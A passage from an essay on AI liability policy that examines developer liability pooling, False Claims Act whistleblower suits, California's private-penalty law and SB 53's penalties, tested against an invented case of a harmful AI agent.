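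In the invented case, those developers would normally owe nothing, because the liable developer can pay the victims' $10 billion of claims. If its assets sold for half their value, the other developers would owe $3.5 billion, and every victim would recover in full. But the other developers would still owe nothing towards the $30 billion, because no court has ordered anyone to pay it. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme depends on good liability law.

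### Suing for the government and keeping a share

A legislature can also let private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. The best-known American example is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War, when suppliers were cheating the Union army. A whistleblower who sues a company for defrauding the federal government usually keeps 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In the year to September 2024, whistleblowers filed 979 of these suits, and the government recovered more than $2.4 billion from such cases.

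The whistleblower can sue without having been injured herself. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court reasoned that the government had suffered the injury and had in effect assigned her part of its claim. This would get around the standing problem for many AI harms. But in 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that these whistleblowers exercise government power without the appointment the Constitution requires, and the case went to an appeals court.

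Such a law would have been most useful before the attack. An engineer who knew about the failed tests could have sued while there was still time to fix the agent, using evidence that no attorney general had. Under the existing Act, she would have needed to show that the developer had lied to the government for money, for instance by selling the agent to a federal agency as safe. A state could go further and reward people who prove that a developer broke its own published safety framework. The penalty would have to be larger than SB 53's $1 million, because a quarter of that, $250,000, is not much for an engineer who may never work in the industry again.

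California has tried something similar in employment law. Since 2004, workers have been able to sue for penalties that would otherwise go only to the state. Employers complained that lawyers used the law to extract settlements over trivial mistakes. In 2024 the legislature reduced many penalties and raised the workers' share from 25% to 35%. An AI law would face the same complaint if it covered every late report or missing document, so it might be better to cover only serious violations.

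The Future of Life Institute's model bill gives private people no share of its penalties. A share would not have raised more money after the attack, because the developer had none left. A 25% share would have cut the amount that reached the states from $1 billion to $750 million.
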